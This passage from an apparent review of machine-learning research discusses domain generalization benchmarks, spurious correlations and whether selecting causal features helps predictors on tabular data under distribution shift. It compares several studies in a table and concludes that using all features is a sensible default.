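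Other groups had made similar complaints. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that some well-known datasets have spurious correlations but no new test environment, while others have a new environment but don't reverse the correlations found in training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard image benchmarks are poorly separated. It also suggests that large pretrained models may have been trained on some of the images.

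A benchmark's average can also hide harmful shifts within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of common benchmarks for groups of examples on which accuracy on the line fails. They found groups, sometimes containing more than half the test set, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy. A search designed to find such groups will probably find some by chance, so their existence alone is weak evidence. The size of the groups and the similarity in meaning among their examples are harder to explain by chance.

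This criticism probably also applies to the 16 tables. Using all the features gave the best accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, an instance of accuracy on the line across feature sets. The tables are therefore a poor test of whether causal features withstand a reversal.

But this argument risks being circular. If only benchmarks where ordinary training fails count, ordinary training will always look bad. The tables use real differences between regions, hospitals and schools, and they show that dropping features is likely to reduce accuracy for anyone who expects similar differences. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* partly avoids the problem by recommending data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. These can be chosen as tests because of what happened in the world, before anyone has looked at which method performs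 best.

### When selection pays

The studies differ in who chose the features, whether anyone checked the label's stability given those features, and what changed in the test data:

| Study | Who or what chose | Was the label's stability checked? | Shift in the test data | Did restricting the predictor help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nastl and Hardt | Experts | Not before selection | Natural; no known reversal | No, in 16 of 16 tasks |
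| Reddy and colleagues | The same experts | Estimated, but unreliably | Natural; no known reversal | Arguably causal features about equal to all |
| Machlanski and colleagues | Known in the simulation | Known in the simulation | Complete reversal | Yes |
| Godon and colleagues | Algorithm | Yes, while building the rules | None; same environments as in training | No; equal on one table, worse on five |
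| Malarkkan and colleagues | Algorithm | Only indirectly | Constructed changes in the features | Not compared with all features |
| *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* | Algorithms that learn a representation | Known for the planted correlation | Planted reversal | Only when the correlation was extreme |

None of these studies selects existing features by directly testing their stability and then compares them with the full feature set in a new environment where a real correlation has reversed. Kostin and colleagues' light-tunnel experiment comes closer, but their procedure also used some labels from the new environment, and a laboratory device is much simpler than a hospital.

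The pattern still fits the theory fairly well. Restricting the features helps when a feature that the model would otherwise rely on reverses or loses most of its information. It reduces accuracy when the shift is mild, most of all when the restriction also removes real causes or good proxies for hidden ones. The conservative causal sets had this problem, and in several tasks they retained so little information that the models could do no better than guess the majority class. Wan and colleagues similarly found that, without any shift, leaving out a useful feature usually did more harm than keeping a useless one.

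For tabular data like these, using all the features is a sensible default, and dropping one requires a reason specific to that feature. The chest tube is a good candidate for dropping because we know how it comes to be in the image and which patients will not have one. A general suspicion of non-causal features is a much weaker reason, since many of them were stable in these data and some made the predictor more stable.
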